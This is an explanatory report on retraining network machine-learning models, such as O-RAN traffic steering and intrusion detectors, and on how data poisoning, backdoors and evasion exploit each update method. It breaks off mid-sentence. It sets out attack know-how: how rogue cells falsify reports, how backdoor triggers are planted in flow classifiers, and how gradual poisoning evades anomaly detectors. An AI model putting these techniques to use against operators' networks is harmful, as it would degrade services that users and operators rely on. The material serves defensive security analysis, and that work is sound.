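# Continual retraining of machine-learning models in communication networks: poisoning risk, and retraining from scratch compared with fine-tuning

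## Network models and why they are retrained

Continual retraining means repeatedly replacing a machine-learning model in service with a version trained on newer data. Operators of communication networks do this because traffic, equipment and users change, and a model fitted to last month's measurements can perform poorly this month. This creates a security risk, because much of the new data comes from phones and computers that the operator does not control, and anyone who can influence that data can partly influence the next version of the model. Poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. What the attacker gains, and for how long, may depend on whether the operator retrains from scratch or fine-tunes. Retraining from scratch means training a new model without using any of the old model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts),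 while fine-tuning means continuing to train the old model on new data.

A network model is any machine-learning model that works inside a communication network. It may route traffic, forecast load, choose the quality of a video stream or detect intrusions, and it need not be a neural network. Researchers often use similar terms more narrowly. In *From Simulation to Deep Learning*, a survey of wired networks, Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2026) use "network performance model" only for a model that predicts how traffic flows will perform in a given network, for example their delay or packet loss. They treat traffic forecasting and anomaly detection as separate fields. The broad sense is more useful for questions about poisoning because an operator can retrain any of these models on data from the live network.

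### Traffic steering in O-RAN

Each transmitter in a mobile network serves an area called a cell, and a phone is often within range of several cells. Traffic steering means choosing which cell serves which phone. Learned models can do part of this job in O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network), an architecture for the radio part of mobile networks that lets equipment and software from several vendors work together. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two controllers that sit above the base stations. The near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps and handles decisions on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller handles anything slower than that, including policy and managing model training.

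*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) traces a steering decision through this system. A monitoring xApp continuously collects data from the base stations, computes figures for each phone and each cell, and stores them where the other xApps can read them. The figures include the strength and quality of the received signal and the share of radio capacity in use. Every 10 milliseconds, an anomaly-detection xApp checks the figures and lists the phones whose quality of experience looks abnormal. The steering xApp then gets forecasts from a prediction xApp of the service quality each listed phone would have in each cell. It compares these forecasts with a policy from the non-real-time controller, such as a threshold for moving a phone, and either reassigns the phone or leaves it in its current cell.

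The open-source release that Habler and colleagues worked with did not fully implement this design. It had no prediction xApp yet, and its data set was static. The learned part was a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting, inside the anomaly-detection xApp. It classified a phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. The training data came from a simulator, and the labels came from thresholds set by experts. The example therefore shows how the parts connect, but it is weaker evidence of how any operator's live network behaves.

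A slower loop produces the models that the decision loop uses. Raw measurements go into a large store, and a data host extracts, checks and prepares them. The prepared quantities, called features, go into a feature store that several applications can use. A training host takes a data set from the feature store, trains a model, and validates it before deployment. The finished model goes into a model catalogue with its metadata and a list of the features it needs. A serving host fetches the model from the catalogue and runs it on live inputs. In Habler and colleagues' description, the serving host also performs online learning, which changes the model while it is in use. These changes would presumably bypass validation on the training host.

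The O-RAN design allows training on either controller, though Mayhoub and colleagues say it usually happens in the management layer around the non-real-time controller, which has a view of the whole network. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), the non-real-time controller monitors the deployed xApps' performance, determines when one of their models needs retraining, and sends the new model to the near-real-time controller. In *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026), models have an identifier and a version number, and new versions are built periodically from measurement data. An update is one round of collecting data, training and deploying a new version.

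Other network models differ from this one in where their training labels come from. An intrusion detector monitors traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Often nobody confirms whether the alarm was justified, so many detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. They are trained on traffic from a period that the operator assumed was free of attacks.

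Video bitrate selection, by contrast, produces plentiful training labels automatically. A streaming server cuts a programme into chunks a few seconds long and chooses how heavily compressed a version of each chunk to send. *Learning in situ* (2019) describes Fugu, a selection system that ran on Puffer, a research website that streamed live television to the public. Fugu's neural network uses the size of a candidate chunk, the sizes and transmission times of the last eight chunks, and some statistics about the connection to predict how long the candidate will take to arrive. Once the chunk arrives, its actual transmission time serves as the label. Each label therefore depends on the connection of a viewer the operator does not know.

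### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's input data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Here $x$ is an input, such as a phone's signal measurements, and $y$ is the correct output, such as the service quality the phone will get. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes but the relation between input and output, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. In real drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes but $P(x)$ does not. Other authors call these covariate shift and concept drift, respectively.

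*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) gives examples of covariate shift and concept drift from video streaming. If people start to watch over satellite links, the server has to handle kinds of connection that were absent from its training data, which is covariate shift. If a new congestion-control algorithm, which determines how fast a sender transmits, comes into use, the same readings from a connection may imply a different transmission time, which is concept drift. Old samples are still correct but incomplete after covariate shift, whereas concept drift makes some of them wrong, and the model would do better without those. Dietmüller and colleagues point out that concept drift is hard to detect, and that diagnosing it by mistake means throwing away rare samples that took a long time to gather.

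A planned change to a network can cause drift that badly degrades its models. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a cell to a working 5G O-RAN testbed and observed two models that had been accurate until then. One predicted throughput for video users and the other detected anomalies. To measure the drift, they split 20 minutes of traffic from before the change and 20 minutes from after it into two-second segments, and scored each segment's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data, with 1 as the best possible match. Most of the later traffic still resembled the training data, but about 8% of it scored below 0.7, and on those segments the throughput predictor's error rose above 10 megabits per second. The anomaly detector mistook ordinary interference from the new cell for malicious events and raised many false alarms. The similarity score is computed only from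 inputs, so it registers covariate shift. But most of the predictor's failures coincided with changes in radio control policy, such as new handovers to and from the added cell, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outputs had changed too.

Retraining made much less difference on Puffer. In August 2019 its operators ran a randomised trial of Fugu versions last trained in February, March, April and May against the version retrained every day, and *Learning in situ* reports no significant difference between any of them. The trial could have missed a modest gain, because each version had only 106 to 131 days of viewing, and the same work found that stall rates remain uncertain by 10% or more even with 1.75 years of viewing per system. Dietmüller and colleagues later compared the daily-retrained and never-retrained versions over almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved picture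 quality by 0.17% and cut stalled time by 4.17% on average, but it did far better than the never-retrained version in some months and far worse in others. They blame the random choice of training samples, which selects many near-identical ordinary sessions and few difficult ones. A version that favoured rare samples stalled 14% less than the never-retrained version.

The case for retraining is therefore strong when someone reconfigures the network, but much weaker for a streaming service whose conditions change slowly, at least when the retraining data is chosen at random. An operator who retrains daily out of habit may be accepting outsiders' data each time for very little benefit.

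### Ways to update a model

Let $D_i$ be the data collected for update $i$, and $M_i$ the model that the update produces. In general

$$M_i = F(D_1, \dots, D_i;\; M_0, \dots, M_{i-1}),$$

that is, the new model can depend on all the data so far and on all the earlier models. The update methods differ in how much of this they use. In the table, $T(s, D)$ stands for a training run that starts from parameters $s$ and uses data $D$; $r$ is a fresh starting point, usually random; and $P$ is a model that somebody else trained.

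| Method | Starts from | Trains on | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, all past data | Fresh parameters | Everything collected so far | $M_i = T(r,\; D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_i)$ |
| From scratch, sliding window | Fresh parameters | The last $w$ rounds of data | $M_i = T(r,\; D_{i-w+1} \cup \dots \cup D_i)$ |
| Fine-tuning | The deployed model | The newest data | $M_i = T(M_{i-1},\; D_i)$ |
| Transfer learning | An outside model, often with its early layers frozen | The operator's own data | $M_i = T(P,\; D_i)$ |
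| Online learning | The deployed model | One sample or a small batch, as it arrives | $M_i = M_{i-1} - \eta \nabla \ell(M_{i-1}, D_i)$ |

The last line is the usual form of online learning for a neural network, where $\ell$ is the model's error on the new sample, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Online learning is in effect fine-tuning on a very small amount of data at a time.

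The training window is the span of past data used in one update. When an operator trains from scratch on a window of $w$ rounds, each sample is used in $w$ updates, and later models inherit no parameters trained on it. Fine-tuning uses each sample in only one update, but each model starts from the previous model's parameters, so the sample can still affect later models. Training from scratch on all past data never drops a sample, though its share of the total shrinks as more data comes in.

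Real systems mix these methods. Fugu's daily update started from the previous day's parameters and trained on the previous 14 days of data, with recent days weighted more heavily. In the notation above this is $M_i = T(M_{i-1},\; D_{i-13} \cup \dots \cup D_i)$, a sliding window combined with fine-tuning. Each update used only two weeks of data, but its starting parameters derived from every earlier model, back to the first. *ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) forecasts mobile traffic with a group of neural networks, each matched to one traffic regime (defined by the mean and variance of the load). When drift appears, it adjusts only the matching network, using the most recent traffic. This is partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skill that can follow when a network trains only on new data. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for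 accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) proposes a forecaster that fine-tunes gently while its errors stay within their usual distribution and more aggressively once they leave it.

On the O-RAN testbed, fine-tuning was only slightly faster than retraining from scratch, despite its reputation for speed. Yu and colleagues measured how long each model took to reach 95% of its best performance after the new cell went live. The throughput predictor took 29 minutes when the old model was fine-tuned and 31 when a new one was trained from scratch. The anomaly detector took 20 and 21 minutes. These times include the wait for enough data from the changed network, so the small difference may be due as much to slow data collection as to the methods themselves.

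The fine-tuning row does not apply to decision trees, because they have no weights that a few more training steps could adjust. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and standard training chooses the questions one after another from the whole data set. Some algorithms extend a tree as new data arrives, but random forests and boosted trees are normally rebuilt from scratch. Tree-based models are common in networks, where the inputs are often tables of measurements, and the traffic-steering example uses a forest. For these models, the choice is mostly about which data to include, and experiments that compare fine-tuning with retraining on neural networks apply only in part.

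A model retrained from scratch can still be influenced by earlier models. A steering model decides which phones connect to which cells, so it helps determine what the network measures next. Habler and colleagues also describe the model's own classifications being stored in the data repository with the measurements and later used for training. Where that happens, $D_i$ depends on $M_{i-1}$, and an error in one model can pass to its successor through the data even when no parameters are carried over.

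### Poisoning and evasion

Every method in the table takes in new data, which an attacker could poison. Laishram and Phoha (2016) point out in *Curie* that when a system periodically trains a new classifier from a buffer of incoming data, anyone who can place samples in the buffer can affect what the new classifier does. They had security systems such as biometric login in mind, but they tested on images of handwritten digits, adding between 25 and 125 poisoned points to 2,500 images. The poison share, meaning the fraction of the training data in one update that the attacker controls, was therefore about 1% to 5%.

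The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which provides the standard vocabulary, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary inserts or modifies some of the training samples. It classifies these attacks by their aim.

The crudest aim is to make the model too inaccurate to be useful, which NIST calls an availability attack. In traffic steering, Habler and colleagues imagine a quality model that rates one cell as the best choice for every phone, so all the phones connect to it. In one of NIST's examples, attackers sent spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and spam filters trained on it began to reject real messages. These attacks usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

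A targeted attack changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs. A poisoner might want the steering model to make errors for phones in a single cell, or an intrusion detector to miss one type of attack. NIST describes a similar attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to accept them, so the real attack later goes undetected. NIST classifies this example as an availability attack, so the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Targeted attacks are much harder to notice because they may barely change the model's overall accuracy.

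A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, the attackers put a small patch on some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to the attackers' class. In traffic steering, the trigger could be an unusual combination of signal readings that a phone reports when its owner wants a particular result. The attacker has to manipulate the training data first and the live input later. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

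Most poisoning research comes from outside networking. NIST notes that nearly all the targeted techniques it lists had been tried only on images, and that most backdoor attacks were designed for computer vision. Researchers have also planted backdoors in malware classifiers, whose data is closer to network data. These classifiers included random forests and boosted trees, so a model is not safe from poisoning just because it cannot be fine-tuned.

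Attackers also differ in what they control. An attacker who controls the labels can attach wrong labels to ordinary samples, which is called label flipping. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can change only the inputs, and the labels come from another source, such as the expert threshold in the steering example. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples, but they are the more realistic assumption for a phone that can alter only its own measurements. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that change a model's parameters directly.

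In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. Habler and colleagues demonstrated this offline on the random forest from the steering example. They started from one poor and one excellent signal and queried the model repeatedly until they found a signal that was excellent by the expert thresholds but that the forest classified as poor. A phone that could produce such readings would keep its good connection while the network treated it as a problem case, wasting capacity on needless checks and moves. The attack did not change the forest, so other phones got the same answers as before.

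Retraining can turn an evasion attack into a poisoning attack. If the network stores the misleading readings with the model's wrong classifications and trains the next update on them, an attack on one input alters the model that serves every user. Habler and colleagues describe this route for traffic steering, but they tested only the evasion step and did not measure how inaccurate the retrained model would become.

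## How outsiders' data reach the training set

An attacker can poison a network model by changing data that the network records and later uses for training, without breaking into the computer that trains the model. The data could be a phone's reading, a base station's report, an entry in a shared database or a label. These entry points differ in how much data an attacker can change through them and how much access the attacker needs beforehand.

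### Measurements from phones

A phone's owner controls its readings and needs only an ordinary subscription to send them. Habler and colleagues assume that a malicious phone can falsify its measurements or behave in ways that produce misleading ones. The phone also shows which cell is serving it, so the owner can tell whether the steering model has reacted. The owner cannot see how confident the model was, change other people's readings or write labels.

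Habler and colleagues point out that the traffic-steering software does not check measurements from phones or cells for adversarial manipulation. False readings can therefore get into the training data.

The share of poisoned samples in the training set depends on how many phones the attacker has and how the operator picks samples. One phone among thousands would contribute very little to a random sample. A method that favours rare samples, like the one Dietmüller and colleagues tried on Puffer, might select that phone's odd readings far more often. Favouring rare samples made retraining more useful on Puffer, but it could also make poisoning easier.

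Outsiders can influence the labels of some models as well as the inputs. A Puffer viewer who deliberately slowed their own connection would change the transmission times that Fugu uses as labels, along with the inputs for later chunks.

### Reports from a rogue cell

A cell reports on its own load and on all the phones connected to it, so its operator controls much more data than any phone owner does. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) consider networks in which several companies run cells under a common controller. When a customer's own operator lacks capacity, another company's cell serves the customer and that company is paid, so each company has a reason to attract more phones than its cells can serve well. The attacker can falsify its own cell's reports and knows how the network steers phones to cells. Someone who compromised a cell through its supply chain would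 have the same powers in a network with only one operator.

Aizikovich and colleagues tested the attack in a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones, connected to the open-source O-RAN controller software. The rogue cell trained a substitute for the model that predicts service quality. It then searched for small changes to its reports that moved the prediction into a better category, and sent the altered reports to the controller. It served 10.61 phones on average, against 4.27 when it reported honestly. This is an increase of about 148%. The abstract gives the increase as 248.5%, which is actually the ratio of the two figures. One neighbouring cell dropped from 14.34 phones to 8.21.

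The attack counts as evasion because it alters live reports, but it is also close to poisoning. Each time the steering xApp requests a forecast, the quality predictor fits a new vector autoregression (a model that forecasts several quantities from their past values) for each neighbouring cell. It probably fits the model to the cell's recent reports. If so, the false reports also serve as training data until they are too old to be included.

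Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector for false reports and trained it only on simulated traffic from honest cells. Its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 99.2% as they gave it more of this data. An operator would presumably have to train such a detector on reports from the live network. If a cell there had sent false reports from the start, they would help set the detector's baseline for normal reports.

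### Telemetry altered in transit

An attacker can also alter reports on their way from the base stations to the near-real-time controller. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis et al., 2025) considers an attacker who intercepts this link or takes over a base station and sends false reports from it. (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are measurements such as throughput and use of radio capacity.) Interception requires a position on the link and a flaw in its protection, which are much harder to get than a phone, but it lets the attacker rewrite the figures of every phone whose reports cross the link.

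Despite its title, the work deals only with live inputs. Alimohammadi and colleagues emulated 50 phones and three base stations for three hours and recorded each phone's figures every second. For some phones, they then replaced the real figures with random ones, drawn from a distribution whose mean and covariance they had multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5. They trained a neural network to spot the false figures, and it detected 62% to 99% of them. It did worst when the changes were small and it saw only a few consecutive reports. They argue that the potential damage to traffic steering and energy saving is high, but they did not measure the effect on any control decision.

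Small changes may be of little use to an attacker who wants an immediate effect, but a poisoner can wait for the next update. If a detector like this one screened the training data, the false reports that got through would mostly be the subtle ones. The proposed system also only tags suspicious reports and leaves each xApp to handle them, so an operator would need a separate rule to keep tagged reports out of the training set.

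### Write access to shared storage

An attacker who gets a malicious xApp installed may be able to change measurements from any phone or cell once they are in the storage that xApps share. Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) assume in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* that such an xApp can read and write the shared data. They support this with earlier research and with a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security working group, which they cite as evidence that these databases lack robust authentication or authorisation.

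The experiment used 1,016 signalling messages between phones and the network. The researchers replaced some letters in five of the messages with nearly identical ones from other alphabets. They then ran ten autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag whatever they reproduce badly. All ten crashed on the first altered message because their input encoding could not handle the unfamiliar characters.

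This attack also targeted live inputs, and it disabled the detectors without changing what they had learned. Dayaratne and colleagues note that error handling could prevent the crash, but the detector might then skip the messages it could not encode. If a training pipeline skipped messages in the same way, an attacker could keep chosen records out of the training set while the stored text still looked intact to a person.

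The data a malicious application can reach depend on the component it controls. In Habler and colleagues' analysis, a developer who controls the data-collection component can access raw measurements, one who controls the data host can access features, and one who controls the training host can access the finished training set. Suppliers of the underlying cloud software or hardware could access all three. A vendor could also deliver an xApp whose model already contains a backdoor, without touching the operator's data.

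### Labels

Habler and colleagues rate the threshold-based labels in traffic steering as very hard to manipulate, but the thresholds apply to measurements that an attacker may be able to falsify. A phone can get its signal labelled "poor" by reporting it as weaker than it is, which is still a clean-label attack.

When analysts write the labels, an attacker has to deceive an analyst, take over an analyst's account or work for a company that supplies labels. Habler and colleagues count outside labellers among the suppliers they assume have full control over the training set. When an intrusion detector instead learns from a period assumed to be clean, an attacker who is already active during that period gets the label "normal" without touching any labelling system.

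Labels produced by an earlier model are the most exposed to poisoning, because an attacker who fools that model also chooses the label used in the next update. Habler and colleagues describe this route for traffic steering, but they also say that expert rules supply the labels, and they do not reconcile the two accounts.

The source of the label matters when the deployed forest makes a mistake. A phone might send a signal that is excellent by the thresholds but that the forest classifies as poor. If the stored signal is labelled using the thresholds, the next forest trains on a difficult example with the correct label. Defenders deliberately do much the same in adversarial training, adding misleading inputs with correct labels to the training data. If the old forest's answer is used as the label instead, the next forest learns the mistake.

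### Expert ratings for traffic steering

Habler and colleagues turned their threat analysis, which they published in 2022 and revised in 2023, into a questionnaire and a scoring tool. The tool computes the risk $R$ of an attack technique in the hands of a particular attacker as

$$R = E \times I \times L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\, s_k.$$

Here $E$ is the technique's effectiveness, between 0 and 1, which they assign from earlier research. $I$ is the impact on the application, scored 6 for medium and 10 for very high. $L$ is the likelihood, an average over the $n$ capabilities and conditions relevant to the technique. For each one, $q_k$ is how much the technique depends on it and $s_k$ is how strongly it favours the attacker, both from 0 to 1. For instance, they judge it "Easy" for malicious phones to falsify raw measurements, which gives a score of 0.8.

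The worked example is traffic steering, with malicious phones as the attackers. The table shows the ratings for poisoning and for two kinds of evasion: white-box, where the attacker knows the full model, and query-based, where the attacker sees only how the model responds.

| Technique | Intended effect | $E$ | $I$ | $L$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box poisoning | Wrong output on every input | 1 | 10 | 0.790 | 7.90 |
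| White-box evasion | Wrong output on every input | 1 | 10 | 0.729 | 7.29 |
| White-box poisoning | Wrong output on chosen inputs | 1 | 6 | 0.790 | 4.74 |
| White-box evasion | Wrong output on chosen inputs | 1 | 6 | 0.729 | 4.37 |
| Query-based evasion | Wrong output on every input | 0.5 | 10 | 0.729 | 3.64 |
| Query-based evasion | Wrong output on chosen inputs | 0.5 | 6 | 0.729 | 2.19 |

White-box poisoning has the highest score of any technique in the example, 7.90, but this score is better read as a worst case than as the risk from an ordinary phone. The technique requires write access to the training data and perfect knowledge of how the model works. The questionnaire assumes that the attacker can learn the model because O-RAN software is open and the models may be available for download. Elsewhere in the same analysis, however, an attacker using a phone knows only what task the model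 performs, can falsify only the phone's own readings and can see only the network's decisions. A downloaded copy would also soon differ from a model that the operator keeps retraining on its own measurements.

The questionnaire also asks how often the operator retrains the model, and whether it does so from scratch or by fine-tuning or transfer learning. For traffic steering, the answers are "Always" and "Train from scratch". "Always" scores 1, the value most favourable to the attacker, and "Train from scratch" probably does too. The worksheet lists two adjacent scores, 1 and 0.4, for the questions on retraining method and model complexity. The 0.4 is probably the complexity score, because it also counts towards attacks that copy a model or exhaust its computing resources, and these plausibly depend on complexity but hardly on the retraining method.

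If that reading is right, the tool scores retraining from scratch as the worst answer an operator can give. Habler and colleagues do not explain why or print the full scale of answers, so it is unclear how much lower fine-tuning would score. Even a 0 for fine-tuning would lower the top risk by only about one point out of ten, because the likelihood is an average of about ten scores.

All these numbers are expert ratings. Habler and colleagues demonstrated only one attack, query-based evasion, which has some of the lowest scores in the table, so no experiment supports ranking poisoning above evasion.

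### Measured poisoning of traffic classifiers

In experiments reported in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in two common kinds of network traffic classifier: gradient-boosted decision trees and a simple neural network. The models used connection logs, which record details such as port, protocol, duration and number of bytes, but not the content of the traffic.

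They used three public data sets. The first contains about nine million connections from a university network, a small minority of them from a botnet called Neris. The second mixes ordinary traffic with traffic from the Zeus and Ares malware. The third contains traffic from ordinary applications, and they used it to test whether an attacker could disguise video as file transfer or chat, as someone might to get around a company ban.

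The threat model is fairly realistic. The attacker runs software on machines inside the monitored network and can add connections, but cannot remove existing ones, change labels or otherwise interfere with training. The attacker also has a small set of labelled traffic similar to the operator's own. In the Neris experiments, this set was 15% of the recording period that also supplied the test data, so it was probably a better sample than a real attacker would have.

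To build the trigger, Severi and colleagues estimated which features most influence the classifier, then searched the malicious traffic for a short run of connections with suitable values for those features. They added these connections to benign traffic in the training set. The model learned to associate the pattern with benign traffic, so it could classify malicious traffic that carried the pattern as benign. The attacker did not need to query the operator's model to choose features. On the Neris data, features chosen with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own sample worked at least as well on average.

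With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate against the boosted trees reached up to 0.7. At 1%, it reached 0.95. The neural network was generally more resistant, although some triggers still succeeded about 70% of the time. Ordinary accuracy barely fell, with an average drop of less than 0.037 in F1 score, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. A standard anomaly detector trained on clean data almost completely failed to detect the poisoned samples. Results on the other two data sets were similar, though the application data set was so small that 0.1% of its training data could be a single sample.

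An attacker with a few infected machines seems able to reach poison shares this small. In these experiments, one data point summarised 30 seconds of one machine's connections to one port, so a machine that used a single port continuously would produce 2,880 data points a day. In a training set of a million points, a poison share of 0.1% is 1,000 points, which one machine would produce in less than nine hours. Getting the right labels is harder, because the attack works only if the operator continues to label the machine's traffic as benign after the extra connections appear. An operator that assumed the training period was clean would do so.

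The way a model represents traffic also affects how well poisoning works. When Severi and colleagues replaced the hand-designed statistics with features learned by an autoencoder, the attack's success rate against the neural network fell to 0.066 at a 1% poison share, though it rose to 0.406 at 5% and 0.634 at 10%. These models also grouped traffic differently, into blocks of 100 connections, and each trigger took up 50 of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned features. Still, an attack that needs little poisoned data against one design can need much more against another.

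### From live inputs to a retrained model

The O-RAN experiments from 2025 all falsified live data. The rogue cell misled a predictor, the altered telemetry was used to test a detector, and the altered messages crashed a detector. Training-data poisoning in O-RAN appears mainly in threat lists. In their 2026 survey, Mayhoub and colleagues list it alongside evasion, warn that poisoned data sets can plant backdoors in xApps, and conclude that operators need to secure the whole training pipeline as well as the running model.

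An attacker who can fool a deployed model with false data can't necessarily poison its training. The network has to store the data, the data has to remain after cleaning, and the operator has to include it in the training window with a label that helps the attacker. Even then, an input chosen to fool the current model may have little effect on the retrained one.

None of these studies ran a full retraining loop, in which manipulated data enters an update, the network deploys the new model, and that model affects the data for the next update. Severi and colleagues trained on poisoned data but did not run later updates, so their success rates cannot show whether an attacker's influence grows over repeated updates. In Aizikovich and colleagues' simulator, the controller's decisions move phones between cells, which changes the next reports. Adding a store of past reports and a model that retrains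 on them at regular intervals to this simulator would complete the loop.

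## How repeated retraining adds up an attacker's influence

Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to get poisoned data into the model, and a successful attempt can make the next one easier. It may leave poisoned samples in the training window, altered parameters that the next model inherits, or a changed standard for which new data look normal. Most of the evidence on this build-up is mathematical, and the experiments that test it largely use web traffic and image data.

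### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that an attacker succeeds in any one update with probability $p$, independently of the other updates. The chance of at least one success in $n$ updates is then

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 41% over a year of weekly updates and 97% over a year of daily ones. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that $p$ stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the difference in risk between daily and weekly retraining may not be this large.

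Successive updates usually go through the same pipeline with the same checks, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If an operator thinks it equally likely that the checks always stop an attack and that they let it through 2% of the time, the average chance of success per update is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in a year is now about 33% with weekly updates and 50% with daily ones. More attempts don't help against a pipeline that always stops the attack. But an attacker who can see how the network reacts may learn from each failure, in which case $p$ rises over time.

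$p$ probably also depends on how often the operator retrains, because a daily update uses only a seventh as much data as a weekly one. If $p$ shrinks in proportion, it falls to about 0.14% per day, and the yearly chance of success is 41% on either schedule. But some attackers are limited by how many samples they can send, not by their share of the traffic. If an operator collects 10,000 samples a week, an attacker who can send 100 of them in a single day controls 1% of the weekly batch but 7% of that day's batch.

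The formula also does not account for how long a success lasts. Suppose the operator trains every model from scratch on new data alone, so each success ends at the next update. With $p = 1\%$, the model is then poisoned for an average of 3.65 days a year, whether updates are daily or weekly. Daily updates lead to more incidents, but each lasts a day instead of a week. Daily updates therefore help an attacker who needs the model to fail once, at any time, but not one who needs it to fail on a particular date. If each new model starts from the previous model's parameters, a success may last beyond the next update.

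### Poison share under each update method

The update method determines how much the poisoned data are diluted and how long they stay in the training set. Suppose an operator collects 10,000 new samples for each update, and an attacker poisons 100 of the samples for update 20 and no others. The table shows the share of poisoned samples under each method.

| Training data | Update 20 | Update 24 | Update 25 | Update 40 |
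|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest data only (fine-tuning or transfer learning) | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of the last five updates | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| All past data | 0.05% | 0.042% | 0.04% | 0.025% |

The attacker's share of the training data is highest with fine-tuning and a fifth as large with the five-update window. With all past data, the share in update $i$ is $1\%/i$, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

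An attacker can still influence a fine-tuned model after the poisoned samples have left the training data, because the model inherits parameters that those samples helped to set. Transfer learning avoids this if the operator starts from the same outside model each time, though someone may have poisoned that model too. Fugu, the video system, was fine-tuned daily on a 14-day window, so a poisoned sample would have stayed in its data for 14 updates and could still have affected its starting parameters after that.

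These differences shrink if the attack continues. If every update from the 20th on contains 100 poisoned samples, the poisoned share of the training data stays at 1% under fine-tuning and reaches 1% by update 24 with the five-update window. When the model is retrained on all past data, the share is about 0.5% at update 40 and 0.8% at update 100. Retraining on a long history therefore protects well against a brief attack but only delays the effect of a steady one.

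In online learning, the order of the samples also matters. If the 100 poisoned samples arrive one after another, the attacker controls all the data for 100 consecutive steps, even though poisoned samples make up 1% of the data over the whole period.

Severi and colleagues' backdoor attack on boosted trees could succeed with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, so diluting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.2% might not stop it. Dilution also leaves the number of poisoned samples unchanged, and a flexible model may still learn a rare pattern from 100 examples if no clean samples contradict it.

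### Gradual poisoning

Many systems use the current model to screen new data and discard whatever looks abnormal before training on the rest. This stops an attacker from adding extreme samples all at once. In gradual poisoning, the attacker instead sends samples that the current model only just accepts. The next model, trained on these samples, accepts slightly more unusual ones, so the attacker can go a little further each time the system retrains.

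Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker's influence can build up in a very simple detector. The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point and stores the centre $c$ of the normal points. It raises an alarm when a new point is further than a fixed radius $r$ from the centre. Otherwise, it accepts the point and moves the centre slightly towards it. The attacker knows the detector's state and wants it to accept a malicious point that currently lies outside the radius.

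The best strategy is to place each poisoned point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious point. Let $D_i$ be how far the centre has moved in that direction after $i$ poisoned points, measured in radii, and let $n$ be the number of points in the original training set. If the detector keeps all its data, the next poisoned point is one of roughly $n+i$ and moves the centre by about $1/(n+i)$ radii. These steps get smaller and add up to at most

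$$D_i \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

If the detector keeps only $n$ points' worth of data, every step has the same size and

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

With a training set of 1,000 points and an attacker who supplies all the new data, the difference becomes very large for distant targets:

| Shift needed, in radii | Poisoned points if the detector keeps all data | Poisoned points with a fixed window |
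|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The exponential growth in the middle column comes from earlier work by Nelson and Joseph (2006). It seems to strongly favor keeping all the data, but Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector that never discards old data cannot adapt to changing traffic.

Their experiments suggest that the advantage of keeping all the data would also be small in practice. They used real web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 exploits from a penetration-testing toolkit. The exploits were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to send only about 3% to 10% more points if all the data were kept. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) also report a test on 250 training requests in which the attacker supplied all new data. Overwriting 2%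 to 35% of the training set was enough to get each exploit accepted.

The $i/n$ result is for a detector that replaces part of its old average with each new point. Kloft and Laskov treat a window that drops its oldest point as essentially the same case. A direct calculation for that window also gives linear growth, but at up to twice the speed. Once poisoned points fill the window, the centre trails the newest point by about the distance the centre moves in half a window of points. That distance is one radius, so the centre moves two radii for every full window of poisoned points.

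### When clean traffic keeps arriving

An attacker rarely controls all the new data, and clean traffic pulls the centre back. Let $\nu$ be the fraction of new points that the attacker supplies. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, each poisoned point still pushes it forward by $1/n$ radii, while each clean point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the shift can never exceed an average of

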